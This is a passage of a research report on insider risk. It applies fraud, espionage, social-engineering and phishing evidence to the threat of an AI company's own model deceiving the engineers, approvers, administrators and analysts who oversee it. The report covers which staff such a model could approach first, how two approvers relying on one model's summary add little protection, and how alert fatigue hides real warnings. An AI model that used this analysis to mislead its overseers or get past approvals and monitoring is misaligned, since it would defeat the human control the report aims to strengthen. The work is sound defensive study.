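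Losses vary by department as well as by rank. The median loss in the 74 cases from information technology departments was $150,000, three times the median in customer service and more than the median for managers. Information technology is ACFE's closest category to access administrators, though it includes many other jobs. Losses also rise with length of service, from $50,000 in a person's first year to $200,000 after ten years. Some of this rise is probably due to rank, since long-serving employees tend to hold more senior posts.

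The collection is also relevant to two-person approval, because almost half of the frauds involved more than one perpetrator. The median loss was $55,000 for people acting alone, $125,000 for pairs and $324,000 for groups of three or more. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls more easily. Fraudsters who want help have to find a willing accomplice and trust them to keep quiet, whereas a model that misled two approvers would not need them to conspire or know each other.

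### Spies and saboteurs

Rank seems to matter less in Herbig's espionage cases than in the fraud cases. Of the 209 offenders, 85 were in uniform. Of those 85, 54 held one of the six lowest enlisted grades and only ten were officers. Enlisted personnel far outnumber officers, so these figures don't show that a private is more likely to spy than a colonel, but people without high rank often had access to something worth stealing. John Walker, whose exposure led to the founding of PERSEREC, was a Navy radioman who worked with ciphers and spied for 20 years.

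Formal clearance is a poor guide too. Of those who began spying between 1947 and 1979, 18% held no security clearance at the time, compared with 43% of those who began after 1990. Part of the rise is probably because the authorities now count export violations and the theft of trade secrets as espionage. Contractors' share of the cases also grew, from 12% to 21%. Herbig did not put a value on the damage each spy in the record did, so the data don't show which positions led to the most harm.

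Carnegie Mellon University's CERT team has collected cases of computer misuse in a database, which held more than 700 by the start of 2012, according to *Insider Threat*, a page from the university's Software Engineering Institute. According to an FBI presentation that cites CERT, system administrators were 90% of the people who sabotaged IT systems. In the same presentation, administrators account for 0.8% of the FBI's own internal incidents.

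The two figures are compatible. Sabotage requires control over systems, and administrators are the people who have it, while the FBI's figure seems to cover incidents of every kind. Administrators may therefore cause very few of a company's insider incidents but nearly all of its sabotage. An AI company would do well to ask separately who could leak weights, who could corrupt training and who could switch off monitoring, because a ranking by total incidents would put administrators near the bottom.

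### Insiders who acted for someone else

Most of the insiders in these records acted deliberately. ACFE defines occupational fraud as deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment, so an employee who pays a false invoice in good faith cannot be a perpetrator in its data. A misled overseer is more like the insiders whom someone else recruited, pressured or deceived.

Of the 67 Americans who began spying after 1990, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 60% of the second group, and family or friends recruited the rest, roughly eleven people. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people are often recruited by someone they already trust.

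Benjamin Bishop's case comes close to manipulation. Bishop, a retired army officer, worked as a contractor at US Pacific Command and held a top-secret clearance. He began a relationship with a Chinese graduate student who asked for help with her research, and he passed her classified information. The press called it a honey trap, though prosecutors never charged her. His lawyer blamed love and said Bishop had not meant to harm the United States. But Bishop disguised her name on the forms where he had to declare foreign contacts, so he knew he had something to hide. An engineer who approves a harmful change because its description is false has no similar sign that anything is wrong.

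A recruit can also cause harm indirectly, by recruiting someone who works in another position. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student. She later worked as a lawyer for several US agencies and passed on secrets herself, but Herbig considers recruiting a fellow student, Ana Montes, to be her real success. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years. Ranking staff exposure by job title would have placed Velazquez well below Montes and missed the connection between them. In an AI company, a trusted colleague who passes on a model's claims could have a similar effect without being disloyal.

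Martin and Mercer believe that insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence agency, recruits and directs them. ACFE's fraud loss figures loosely fit this view. The median loss was $200,000 when fraudsters worked with other employees, $240,000 when they worked with vendors and $372,000 when they worked with customers. An outsider can supply what the insider lacks, such as a plan or somewhere to send the money. A capable model might likewise supply a plan to an overseer who has only the access.

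The CERT team classes people who were deceived as unintentional insiders. The security company LevelBlue quotes the team's definition of an unintentional insider as someone who has or had authorised access and who causes harm, or makes serious harm much more likely, "through action or inaction without malicious intent". This describes a manipulated overseer well, but it also covers people nobody deceived, such as someone who leaves a laptop on a train.

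The difference in motive limits how far lessons about detection carry over. In Herbig's most recent group, money was a motive for 28% and divided loyalties for 22%, with grievance, recognition and the wish to please someone behind many of the rest. Motives like these show in people's behaviour. ACFE's examiners reported at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of cases, most often that the person was living beyond their means. A misled overseer has no improper motive and shows none of these signs, so a company has to check the decisions instead of watching the person. Unlike a fraudster, an honest engineer has no reason to hide an approval and will probably answer a colleague's questions about it openly. The error may therefore come to light quickly if somebody asks, but otherwise it may last indefinitely.

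### The critical path and its power to predict

The best-known theory of how employees become insiders is the critical-path model, which Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, built from case histories. It has four elements, which tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, a record of breaking rules or ties to an adversary.
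2. Stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial.
3. Concerning behaviour that colleagues or managers can see, such as security violations or repeated quarrels.
4. A poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or dismiss the person in a way that makes matters worse.

One of their examples is a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' communications. Several years later he launched hacking attacks on the company, and after he was caught he said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. Few employees show all four elements, and support from a manager can keep a person from going on to do harm.

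Strain at work is common in the records. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before giving information to a foreign government. In the study Schneier discussed, 62% of cases followed a negative event at work. Among the fraudsters ACFE studied, 45% had trouble such as a poor performance review, a refused promotion or fear of losing their job. The three studies count different things, but the link looks weaker for fraud than for spying.

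None of these figures shows that strain predicts harm, because none comes with a figure for similar employees who did nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom will commit a hostile act, and that 40% of all employees have a bad experience at work in the same period. If 92% of the future offenders also have one, four or five of them will be among the roughly 2,000 employees with a bad experience. Knowing that an employee had a bad experience raises the chance that they will commit a hostile act from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 435.

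Shaw and Sellers would reply that risk comes from an accumulation of factors, not a single one. If a full assessment found four of the five insiders and wrongly flagged only 2% of everyone else, the company would have a list of 104 names, 100 of them innocent. That list would be good enough for deciding whom to offer help, but not for treating anyone as a suspect.

Shaw and Sellers also apply the model to Benedict Arnold, Chelsea Manning and Aaron Alexis, who carried out the 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard. The model fits all three, but warning signs are much easier to find once the outcome is known. Later work has turned the model into scoring tools, and Shaw reports in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* that the short version correlates closely with the long one. This shows that the two tools agree, but it is little evidence that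 either can identify an insider in advance. Shaw calls the model a useful heuristic that was never meant to be definitive. Martin and Mercer say that practitioners across the field still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors.

The model has even less direct support when applied to misled overseers, because it explains how people come to intend harm. Two parts of it may still be useful. The first is immaturity, which Shaw has added to the list of predispositions and divided into naivety and gullibility. This comes closer to describing someone who is deceived than anything in the original model. The second is the element about organisational response. If a company humiliates an engineer who admits to having approved a bad change, colleagues who make the same mistake will have a reason to keep quiet.

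### AI companies and the case for personnel security

Known insider cases at AI companies mostly resemble the older records. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a federal jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors said he had secret ties to two Chinese technology companies. Ding was not an executive, and he took what his access as an engineer allowed him to reach. The contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work also acted knowingly. ACFE does not separate AI companies from other technology firms, but its 90 technology cases are similar to its whole collection. Their median loss was the same, at $104,000, and 54% involved more than one perpetrator, compared with 49% overall.

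Martin, a former head of CPNI, and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argue that companies should apply the methods of personnel security to AI systems. An insider is a person who betrays an organisation's trust after being given access to things it values. The same description fits an AI system if "person" is changed to "entity". AI systems vary in how trustworthy they are, they may change after deployment, and outsiders can influence them. Companies should therefore assess them before granting access, monitor them afterwards, and support both with clear responsibility and a good security culture. Apollo Research makes a similar case to the US government, recommending adversarial testing and continuous monitoring for models with access to sensitive systems.

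The analogy between human and AI insiders is strongest for measures that limit what an insider can do. Access controls, monitoring and investigation of leads apply to AI with little change. Vetting works poorly for a model because it has no employment history or debts to check, and its developer may update it after the assessment. Vetting has limits even for people, since 88% of the fraudsters in ACFE's data had never faced a fraud charge. Martin and Mercer concede that the evidence on the origins of insider risk is "flimsy" for humans and AI alike, so a company that borrows these methods is relying more on practical experience than on tested science.

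They treat the AI system as the insider, but in one of their scenarios a model persuades a human systems manager to give it more access. The manager's permissions determine how much the model gains. People tend to accumulate permissions because organisations often fail to cancel their old access when they change jobs. An engineer who has moved between three teams may still be able to approve things for all of them, which would make them more valuable to mislead than their current title suggests. Companies can reduce this exposure by removing old permissions, without predicting who is gullible, unhappy or disloyal.

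## What reports of deception attacks show about who is approached first

A misled overseer is more like an employee whom an outsider tricks into granting access than like most of the insiders in those records. This kind of trickery is called social engineering. Inquiries, lawsuits and company statements describe several such attacks in enough detail to show where the attackers started and who could have stopped them.

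In two of the six cases below, the employees were not really deceived. Attackers bribed Coinbase's support contractors, and Target's analysts misjudged a warning without anyone approaching them. Both cases are useful for comparison because the jobs resemble roles in AI oversight.

| Case | First person approached | Who held the access the attackers wanted | Did a second person have to agree? | Who noticed |
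|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Employees, some without access to the account tools | Staff with the account tools | Not for taking over an account | Employees who reported suspicious calls |
| Clorox, 2023 (alleged) | A contractor on the help desk | An employee in IT security | No, but the rules required an identity check and a notice to the manager | Clorox, after three hours |
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Overseas support contractors | The same contractors | Apparently not | Coinbase's monitoring, according to the company |
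| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | A volunteer software maintainer | The same maintainer | No | An engineer from outside the project |
| Arup, 2024 | A finance employee | The same employee | Unclear | The employee, after the payments |
| Target, 2013 | A refrigeration contractor | Target's own staff | No, but analysts had to act on alerts | US authorities, who told Target |

### First contact and final authority

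In July 2020 a group of young hackers took over the Twitter accounts of public figures, including Joe Biden and Elon Musk, and used them to advertise a cryptocurrency scam. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that some of the employees approached first had no permission to use the account tools, but their logins let the hackers into internal systems, where the hackers learned how the company worked. They then targeted employees who did have permission.

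The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Twitter hack because the victims included cryptocurrency companies that it regulates. SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*, a summary of the department's report, says the later targets included staff who handled sensitive legal requests from around the world. Four employees in all gave up their login details (Cooley, 2020, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report*), and the attack took about 24 hours.

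The first person an attacker contacts may not be the one whose access or approval completes the attack. Twitter could have perfectly trained everyone who used its account tools and still failed to prepare the first employee the attackers contacted, who didn't use them. A company that lists its exposed overseers by their permissions alone would likewise leave out people who lack those permissions but whom an AI system might contact first.

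The Clorox case is an even clearer example of an attacker approaching one person to get another's access. Clorox, which makes cleaning products, is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the allegations. A help-desk worker reset one employee's credentials for an intruder, who used them to study the network and identify a second employee, in IT security. The help desk reset that person's credentials too, which gave the intruder privileged access. In this account, the intruder never had to speak to the security employee, so that employee's own caution made no difference.

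The thieves who attacked Target, an American retailer, first stole a refrigeration contractor's login and eventually reached the company's payment systems, where they took about 40 million card numbers. In the Coinbase, XZ Utils and Arup cases, by contrast, the first person approached already had the access or authority the attackers needed.

None of the six attacks began with an executive, but executives are rare. If they make up 2% of a workforce, as in the earlier invented example, six attackers who chose their first contacts at random would all miss the executives 89% of the time. If half of all attacks began with an executive, six in a row would miss them only 1.6% of the time. The cases therefore suggest that attackers don't usually begin with executives, but they don't show that attackers avoid them. The cases also aren't a random sample, since companies may hide attacks that fooled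 their executives.

In all six cases, the attackers started with someone who could get them to the next step, and that person did not have to be senior. Only two cases fit well with the rival idea that attackers begin with someone who can grant access. Clorox's help desk and the XZ Utils maintainer could both give access to another person. The Coinbase contractors and the Arup employee used their own access, while Target's contractor and some of Twitter's first targets provided a way in.

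Senior people still influenced the outcome by shaping the conditions in which everyone else worked. National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack* (2020), describing the New York report, notes that Twitter had been without a chief information security officer for seven months when it was attacked. The department also found that Twitter had added no significant protections after its staff began working from home in March, although regulators had warned companies about the risk. Jack Dorsey, then the chief executive, told investors that the company had fallen behind on protecting employees from social engineering and on restricting its internal tools.

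### Help desks

A help desk's job is to get people back to work, so a worker who refuses a genuine request has failed. Many people who make genuine requests have lost their passwords and cannot prove who they are in the usual way, by logging in, so a false request can look just like a routine one.

Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Clorox's rules required help-desk workers to send callers to a self-service tool that verified them or, if the tool was unavailable, to check the name of the caller's manager and a user name. After a reset, workers had to email both the employee and the manager. Clorox alleges that the worker in this case made no check and sent no emails.

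The emails could have exposed the intruder quickly, since the real employee would have known that the request was false. But at Clorox, the person responsible for sending them was the one the intruder had just fooled. An automatic notice would have avoided this problem. The fallback check was also weak, because an outsider can often find out who manages whom. The Twitter attackers had researched employees' titles and duties before approaching them, and a model with access to a company's directory would not need to do that research.

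Clorox says its service-desk manager met with Cognizant's managers every week, and that Cognizant repeatedly assured Clorox that workers were following the rules. Such assurances come through managers who would be embarrassed by a failure. Occasional test requests would have given Clorox better evidence.

These are Clorox's claims in a lawsuit for $380 million. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and blames Clorox's "inept internal cybersecurity system". *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit continue. The ruling does not settle whose account is right. The damages figure is Clorox's own and includes about $49 million for repairs, with most of the rest for lost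 business. Clorox has recovered $100 million from insurers.

Cognizant's defence contains a useful point even if it fails in court. A help-desk worker's power depends on what the network lets someone do with a reset password. If a few resets could stop a manufacturer from processing orders normally, Clorox had given its help desk far more power than the job title suggests, perhaps without noticing.

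The matching role in an AI company is the access administrator. Identity checks, the obvious remedy at Clorox, would help an administrator much less. The Clorox intruder posed as an employee, but a model can make a request under its own name or through one of the company's own engineers, and that request would pass any identity check. The administrator would have to judge whether the access is needed, which is harder to reduce to a procedure and depends more on what the model or the engineer says about the task.

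### Outsourced support staff

Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, disclosed in May 2025 that support workers overseas had passed customers' personal details to criminals. Coinbase told customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* that the workers had not exposed passwords, private keys or anything else that would directly open an account. The criminals wanted the details so that they could pose convincingly as Coinbase and persuade customers, who had final authority over the money, to send it to them.

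Coinbase estimated that the breach could cost up to $400 million, so people who could only read records contributed to a loss that could be about as large as the one Clorox claims. Companies tend to guard permission to change things more closely than permission to view them. An overseer's decision to let a model read more files may likewise look harmless, but it could make the model's later claims more convincing.

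Low pay partly explains why the criminals chose support workers, who earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a court complaint against TaskUs, the outsourcing firm that employed some of the workers in Indore, India. The complaint alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. At that rate, 25 photographs would have matched a year's pay, and one worker allegedly took as many as 200 in a day.

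According to the same complaint, this worker and an accomplice allegedly recruited colleagues, and team leaders and operations managers took part. If so, the scheme spread upwards from the lowest rank. TaskUs disputes this, saying that it found only two employees who stole data and that the criminals also targeted Coinbase's own staff. It dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025. That is a large number if only two were guilty, though a firm might dismiss an operation's whole staff as a precaution or for commercial reasons.

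Coinbase and the complaint also disagree about timing. Coinbase put the breach in late December 2024, while the complaint dates the first thefts to September. Coinbase says its monitoring caught the workers and that it had already fired them when a $20 million extortion demand arrived. If the September date is correct, the monitoring took months to catch them. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported the arrest of a former support agent in December 2025.

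Labelers and contract red-teamers most closely resemble the support workers, because they also often work for outside vendors and the AI company does not directly control their pay or supervision. But the support workers knew what they were selling, while a labeler who prefers a misleading answer is doing ordinary work in good faith. A single misled labeler also usually changes almost nothing, though one dishonest support worker could expose thousands of customers. The Coinbase case is therefore a better guide to contractors who have access beyond their assigned tasks than to labelers' ratings.

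### A lone maintainer

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer maintained it largely alone and without pay. An outsider using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021, gained the maintainer's trust and eventually got permission to publish new versions. In early 2024, two of those versions contained a hidden back door that could have given its creators access to a very large number of computers.

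The maintainer had good reason to welcome a competent assistant and little protection against a dishonest one. He had said publicly that he was short of time and that his health limited what he could do, while other accounts, possibly run by the attackers, complained about slow progress. There was no employer to vet the newcomer, and the project didn't require a second person to approve a release.

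Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on XZ Utils, found the back door in March 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. By then the back door had reached mainly test editions of Linux. Freund was investigating the delay rather than reviewing the code, so the contributor's descriptions of the changes could not reassure him. An AI company could deliberately set up a similar check by having some staff measure what approved code does without first reading the model's description of it.

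In AI oversight, the people most like maintainers are the researchers and engineers who approve work, and the closest match is a specialist who is the only person who understands some component. That specialist at least has colleagues, a salary and managers who can reduce the workload. But a coding model has an advantage over Jia Tan, who spent more than two years earning trust, because it gains trust through its normal work, with every accurate change it submits. An AI agent has also approached a maintainer.

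### A finance worker and an imitated superior

Early in 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to accounts that criminals controlled. Hong Kong police said the employee had joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were AI-generated imitations. The employee had been suspicious beforehand, but the call seemed to remove those doubts. The employee discovered the fraud after later checking with head office.

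Finance staff move money when someone with the authority to spend it tells them to. Questioning every senior instruction would usually only slow the work down, and questioning a chief financial officer takes some nerve. It is harder when several familiar colleagues seem to accept the instruction. In this attack, those colleagues looked like independent confirmation, but the attackers had faked all of them. Two approvers have the same weakness if both rely on one agent's summary.

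The attackers at Arup used the chief financial officer's authority without having to deceive that officer. Executives are therefore relevant because attackers can misuse their names even if they never see the request. A company can reduce the danger by giving junior staff an easy way to confirm an instruction directly with the executive, and by never penalising them for using it. Arup's head office provided that confirmation only after the money had gone.

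The comparison with a model is weaker here than elsewhere, because a company's own model normally writes as itself and would be conspicuous if it imitated an executive on a video call. The more likely danger is that it falsely tells an engineer or administrator that someone senior has already agreed. They can check this with one message to the executive, as long as the reply comes from the executive and not from an assistant that runs on the same model.

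### Analysts and false alarms

In late 2013, security software that Target had bought detected the thieves' tools. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2014 that analysts in Bangalore saw the alerts and passed them to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, which took no effective action. By Target's account, its team evaluated the activity and wrongly decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up, and the company began to act only after federal officials contacted it in December. The usual description of the alerts as "ignored" may therefore be unfair.

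Target also pointed out that its systems logged a vast number of events each week. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst receives 200 alerts a day and that one alert in 2,000 is genuine. An analyst who closes every alert without reading it will be right 99.95% of the time and will go ten days, on average, between mistakes. Those mistakes may also stay hidden for weeks, while each hour spent on a false alarm is visible at once, so even a diligent analyst can wrongly learn to ignore alerts.

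On-call engineers and security analysts at an AI company do the same job as Target's analysts, who misread an alert about unfamiliar software even though nobody was trying to deceive them. At an AI company, the alert may be about an agent that colleagues use every day, and it may come with the agent's own explanation. That explanation could help analysts dismiss false alarms faster, but it could also make them more likely to dismiss real ones. The problem is therefore probably worse at an AI company than it was at Target.

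### Second approvals and early warnings

The best evidence on second checks comes from the Twitter attack. The attackers took over 45 accounts, which required only one employee's login, and tried to download the full data of some of them. CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*, drawing on the New York report, states that seven of these download requests succeeded. Another 52 failed because Twitter had a policy of following up such requests by hand. The manual check therefore stopped 88% of the download attempts, even though the attackers were using the same stolen access as in the takeovers.

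The comparison is uncontrolled. The attackers may have cared less about the downloads, and Twitter was already responding to the attack the same day. Still, the department concluded that Twitter could have prevented the takeovers by requiring a second employee to verify powerful actions or by issuing physical security keys.

Too many people could carry out those actions alone. *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) quotes former employees who put the number at more than 1,000 earlier that year, including some contractors. Twitter said that it strictly limited access to people with valid business reasons. Both statements can be true, because a global support operation can give that many people a valid reason for access. Twitter had restricted access to national leaders' accounts after a departing employee briefly deleted Donald Trump's,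 which may be why the attackers hijacked Biden's account and not Trump's. John Adams, a former security engineer at the company, proposed that changing key settings on any account with over 10,000 followers should require two people.

An attacker benefits when many people have the same access, because deceiving one of them is enough. In an invented example where each person acts independently and has a 5% chance of believing a false request, an attacker who tries 50 people has a 92% chance of deceiving at least one. But if each person also has a 10% chance of reporting the request, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. Because both success and a report are likely, the speed of the response matters a great deal. At Twitter, the first warning came from employees who had received the calls. The company had shut the attackers out by 8.41 that evening, several hours after the hijacked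 accounts began to post.

A company studying an attack can easily overlook the people who were not fooled, because nothing went wrong in their work. An engineer who refuses an odd request from a model without reporting it has protected only one decision. Reporting the request could protect everyone else's decisions too, provided that it takes only a minute and somebody reads the reports.

The reported cases probably understate how often a second approver stops an attack. If a colleague had stopped the first transfer at Arup, the company would have written a short internal report and the press would not have covered the attempt.

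### When the deceiver is the company's own model

All these attackers began as outsiders, and they spent much of their effort finding out who held which access and then passing as insiders. A model that works inside a company is already an insider. It may be able to read the staff directory, the code and the record of who approved what, so in a case like Twitter's it could skip the first employee and go straight to the person with the account tools. Compared with these attackers, it would more often start with people who can grant what it wants directly, and junior staff who serve only as a way in would matter less.

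The model is also at a disadvantage compared with the attackers, because the company can keep a record of everything it writes, and staff who become suspicious can search those records for similar requests to other people. A caller whom one employee turns away can try another company the next day under a new name, but if someone reports a model, the company may investigate all its recent work and can withdraw its access everywhere at once. Human attackers do, however, risk punishment that has no equivalent for a model. The US Department of Justice, for example, announced a five-year prison sentence for a British participant in the Twitter attack and other cybercrimes.

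Menn and colleagues point out that logs help investigators after a breach, but prevent one only when alarms or constant reviews draw attention to them. Clorox has recordings of the help-desk calls, which so far have served as evidence in a lawsuit. Twitter had improved its logging of employees' activity before its 2020 breach, after earlier misuse by insiders. An AI company that relies on its logs therefore depends on its analysts to read them in time, and those analysts already have a long queue of alerts.

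## Field studies in workplaces: who is deceived and which safeguards help

In 2020, four Twitter employees gave their login details to attackers who called them. We can't tell whether Twitter's staff were unusually easy to deceive without knowing how many people the attackers called. Their success rate would be 50% if they called eight people, but only 1% if they called 400. Case reports nearly always lack the number of people targeted.

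Employers can supply it by running simulated phishing. Phishing is sending deceptive messages, usually emails, to get people to open a link, reveal a password or run a harmful file. In a simulation, the employer sends the message and records what every recipient does, even if they ignore it.

### Two large phishing studies

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied doctors, nurses and office staff at the University of California San Diego's health system. Both employers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, so the results can show the training's effects. The company also randomised warnings on the emails.

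| | Company | Health system |
|---|---|---|
| Employees tested | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Period | July 2019 to October 2020 | January to October 2023 |
| Emails per person | 8 | Up to 8 |
| Emails that led to a click | 5.7% | About 13% |
| Employees who clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |

The company's lower click rate is partly due to the warnings, which two-thirds of its participants saw. Those who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the emails.

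In both studies, far more people clicked on at least one email than clicked on any particular one. At the health system, 9.7% of employees failed in the first month, and 56% had failed at least once by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and clicked on the last. A company that tests its overseers once and finds that 90% pass has therefore learned little about how many of them a model could mislead through repeated attempts.

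### Differences between jobs

Lain and colleagues grouped employees by how they used computers at work. Those who used a computer every day for repetitive tasks in one specialised program, such as shop workers at a till, clicked most. Office staff who used computers for many purposes clicked less, as did logistics team leaders who hardly used them, and the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. The kind of computer work therefore predicted clicking better than the amount. Lain and colleagues suggest that expectations may explain part of this, since people who rarely deal with email may be more suspicious when some arrives.

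Among AI overseers, labelers are most like the shop workers, because many of them spend the day making repetitive judgements in a single program. The resemblance is loose, since labelers are paid to compare answers critically, while shop workers read email between other duties.

Comparisons between departments are less reliable. *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 68,743 simulated emails sent to 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries. Sales and marketing staff clicked on 14% of them, production and operations staff on 9%, and finance and administration staff on 7%. But the sales figure is based on only 562 emails and the finance figure on 714, and different organisations received different emails. In the campaigns that also asked for login details, finance staff clicked more often than sales staff (10% against 8%), so these results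 are weak grounds for protecting sales staff first.

Technical expertise may not help much either. In a master's thesis, Pavlica (2025) tested 430 people and found no significant difference between job roles, including IT staff, although a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate difference. Braun and colleagues grouped IT and research staff with factory workers, so their data cannot show whether technical expertise helps. They found a click rate of 13% in organisations whose business is producing and sharing knowledge, a category that would include AI companies, compared with 7% in manufacturing.

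Evidence on senior staff is limited, partly because researchers often leave them out. The Italian study *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* excluded top managers because they knew about the campaign. The partner company in Lain and colleagues' study planned an email that imitated its chief executive, then cancelled it after it caused confusion. Öner, Çetin and Savaş (2025), in *Human factors in phishing*, did compare job levels among 8,102 employees of a European financial organisation over two years, and found that higher-level employees often failed to report phishing emails. An executive who deletes a suspicious message without reporting it is safe, but colleagues are not warned. The fraud records show that senior people's misconduct costs more, but these studies do not establish whether senior people are also easier to deceive.

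### Gullible people or convincing messages

The content of a message can matter more than any of these differences between jobs. At the health system, an email about a suspended Outlook account fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in holiday policy fooled 30.8%. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) also found that employees of an Israeli financial institution were more likely to engage with emails that used personalised phrasing, which a company's own model could easily supply.

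If every recipient had been equally likely to click on a given email, about 65% of the health system's employees would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was not much lower, at 56%, so the failures were spread widely rather than coming mainly from a small group of careless people.

People do differ, however. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 campaigns. Those who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. The researchers conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between people rather than an effect of having clicked before. That conclusion is uncertain, because they attribute between 1.4 and 7.1 points of the raw 10.8-point gap to the earlier click and the training page that followed it, and 7.1 points would be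 most of the gap. They also modelled existing records rather than running a randomised trial.

Even if the differences are stable, removing the people who fail a test would achieve little. By the rates above, if the university had excluded everyone who clicked on one email, about one employee in eight, the share clicking on the next would have fallen only from about 10.6% to 9.3%. An AI company that screens its overseers this way would lose many competent people, and a good enough message could still fool those who remain.

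### Group size and the second approver

An organisation can face a high risk of deception even when each person in it is unlikely to be deceived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 people independently has a 5% chance of accepting a deceptive request. The chance that they all refuse is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one accepts is about 99.4%. The same calculation applies to one administrator who judges 100 such requests, provided that each decision is independent. A model that works all day could make that many requests without attracting attention.

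Now suppose two people must approve each request. If they judge independently, the chance that both wrongly approve it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second person follows the first half the time and judges independently otherwise, the chance is 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 2.6%, more than ten times as high. Over 100 requests, the chance of at least one wrongful approval is 22% if both judge independently and 93% if the second follows the first half the time.

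Adding signatures is an inefficient way to make up for approvers' lack of independence. If a third approver follows the second approver's decision half the time, the chance that all three accept one deceptive request is still 1.4%. It takes six such approvers to do better than two independent ones. Six would also take longer, and each might reasonably assume that one of the other five had read the request properly.

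Two people who never speak to each other are still more likely to make the same mistake if they see the same message, because some messages fool many people and others fool almost nobody. Employees at the health system clicked on about 12.7% of emails overall, so two random employees would both click about 1.6% of the time if their clicks were independent. The click rates for the ten different emails imply that two employees who receive the same email would both click about 2.3% of the time.

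The problem could be much worse when two approvers take advice from the same model. Suppose 5% of the model's misleading explanations would convince anyone who relied on them and the rest would convince nobody. Each approver would still accept 5% of the deceptive requests, but both would accept the same ones, so the second signature would add no protection. Using two different models would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

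Company rules that require two people to approve access to model weights therefore depend on what the second person looks at. That person should ideally decide before learning the first person's answer, and work from the original logs or code instead of a summary that both have read. This takes longer than a countersignature. A company that has time to do it for only a few decisions should probably choose the ones it cannot reverse.

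### Training

Training is the most common response to phishing and the one researchers have tested most thoroughly. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, half of the participants saw a page of advice whenever they fell for a simulated phishing email, and half did not. The trained group went on to click 16% more often than the untrained group (3,593 times against 3,087). In a later questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. This may explain the extra clicks, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so the explanation is tentative.

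Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of training page with a control group that saw only an error message. Trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. This benefit was statistically significant but much smaller than the 29-point gap between the weakest and strongest emails. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who had recently finished the health system's compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it months before.

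Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later failing than those who started one and gave up. They may have been more conscientious to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself was partly responsible, because people who completed an ordinary page of advice showed no such benefit. That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since people who answer every question in a quiz may differ from those who scroll to the bottom of a page.

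Requiring employees to finish anti-phishing training does not seem to make them less likely to click on phishing emails. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned employees of an American financial technology firm to a compulsory lecture, a lecture with exercises, or no training until after the test. The 12,511 people who completed the study each received one simulated phishing email. About 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

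More encouragingly, Rozema and Davis found that the difference between trained and untrained people was about nine percentage points more favourable to training on the hardest emails than on the easiest. They suggest that training may give some protection against the most difficult emails, even though it had no significant effect overall. A manipulative model would presumably resemble a hard email more than an easy one. The result is tentative because the untrained group had only 462 people, spread over three levels of difficulty.

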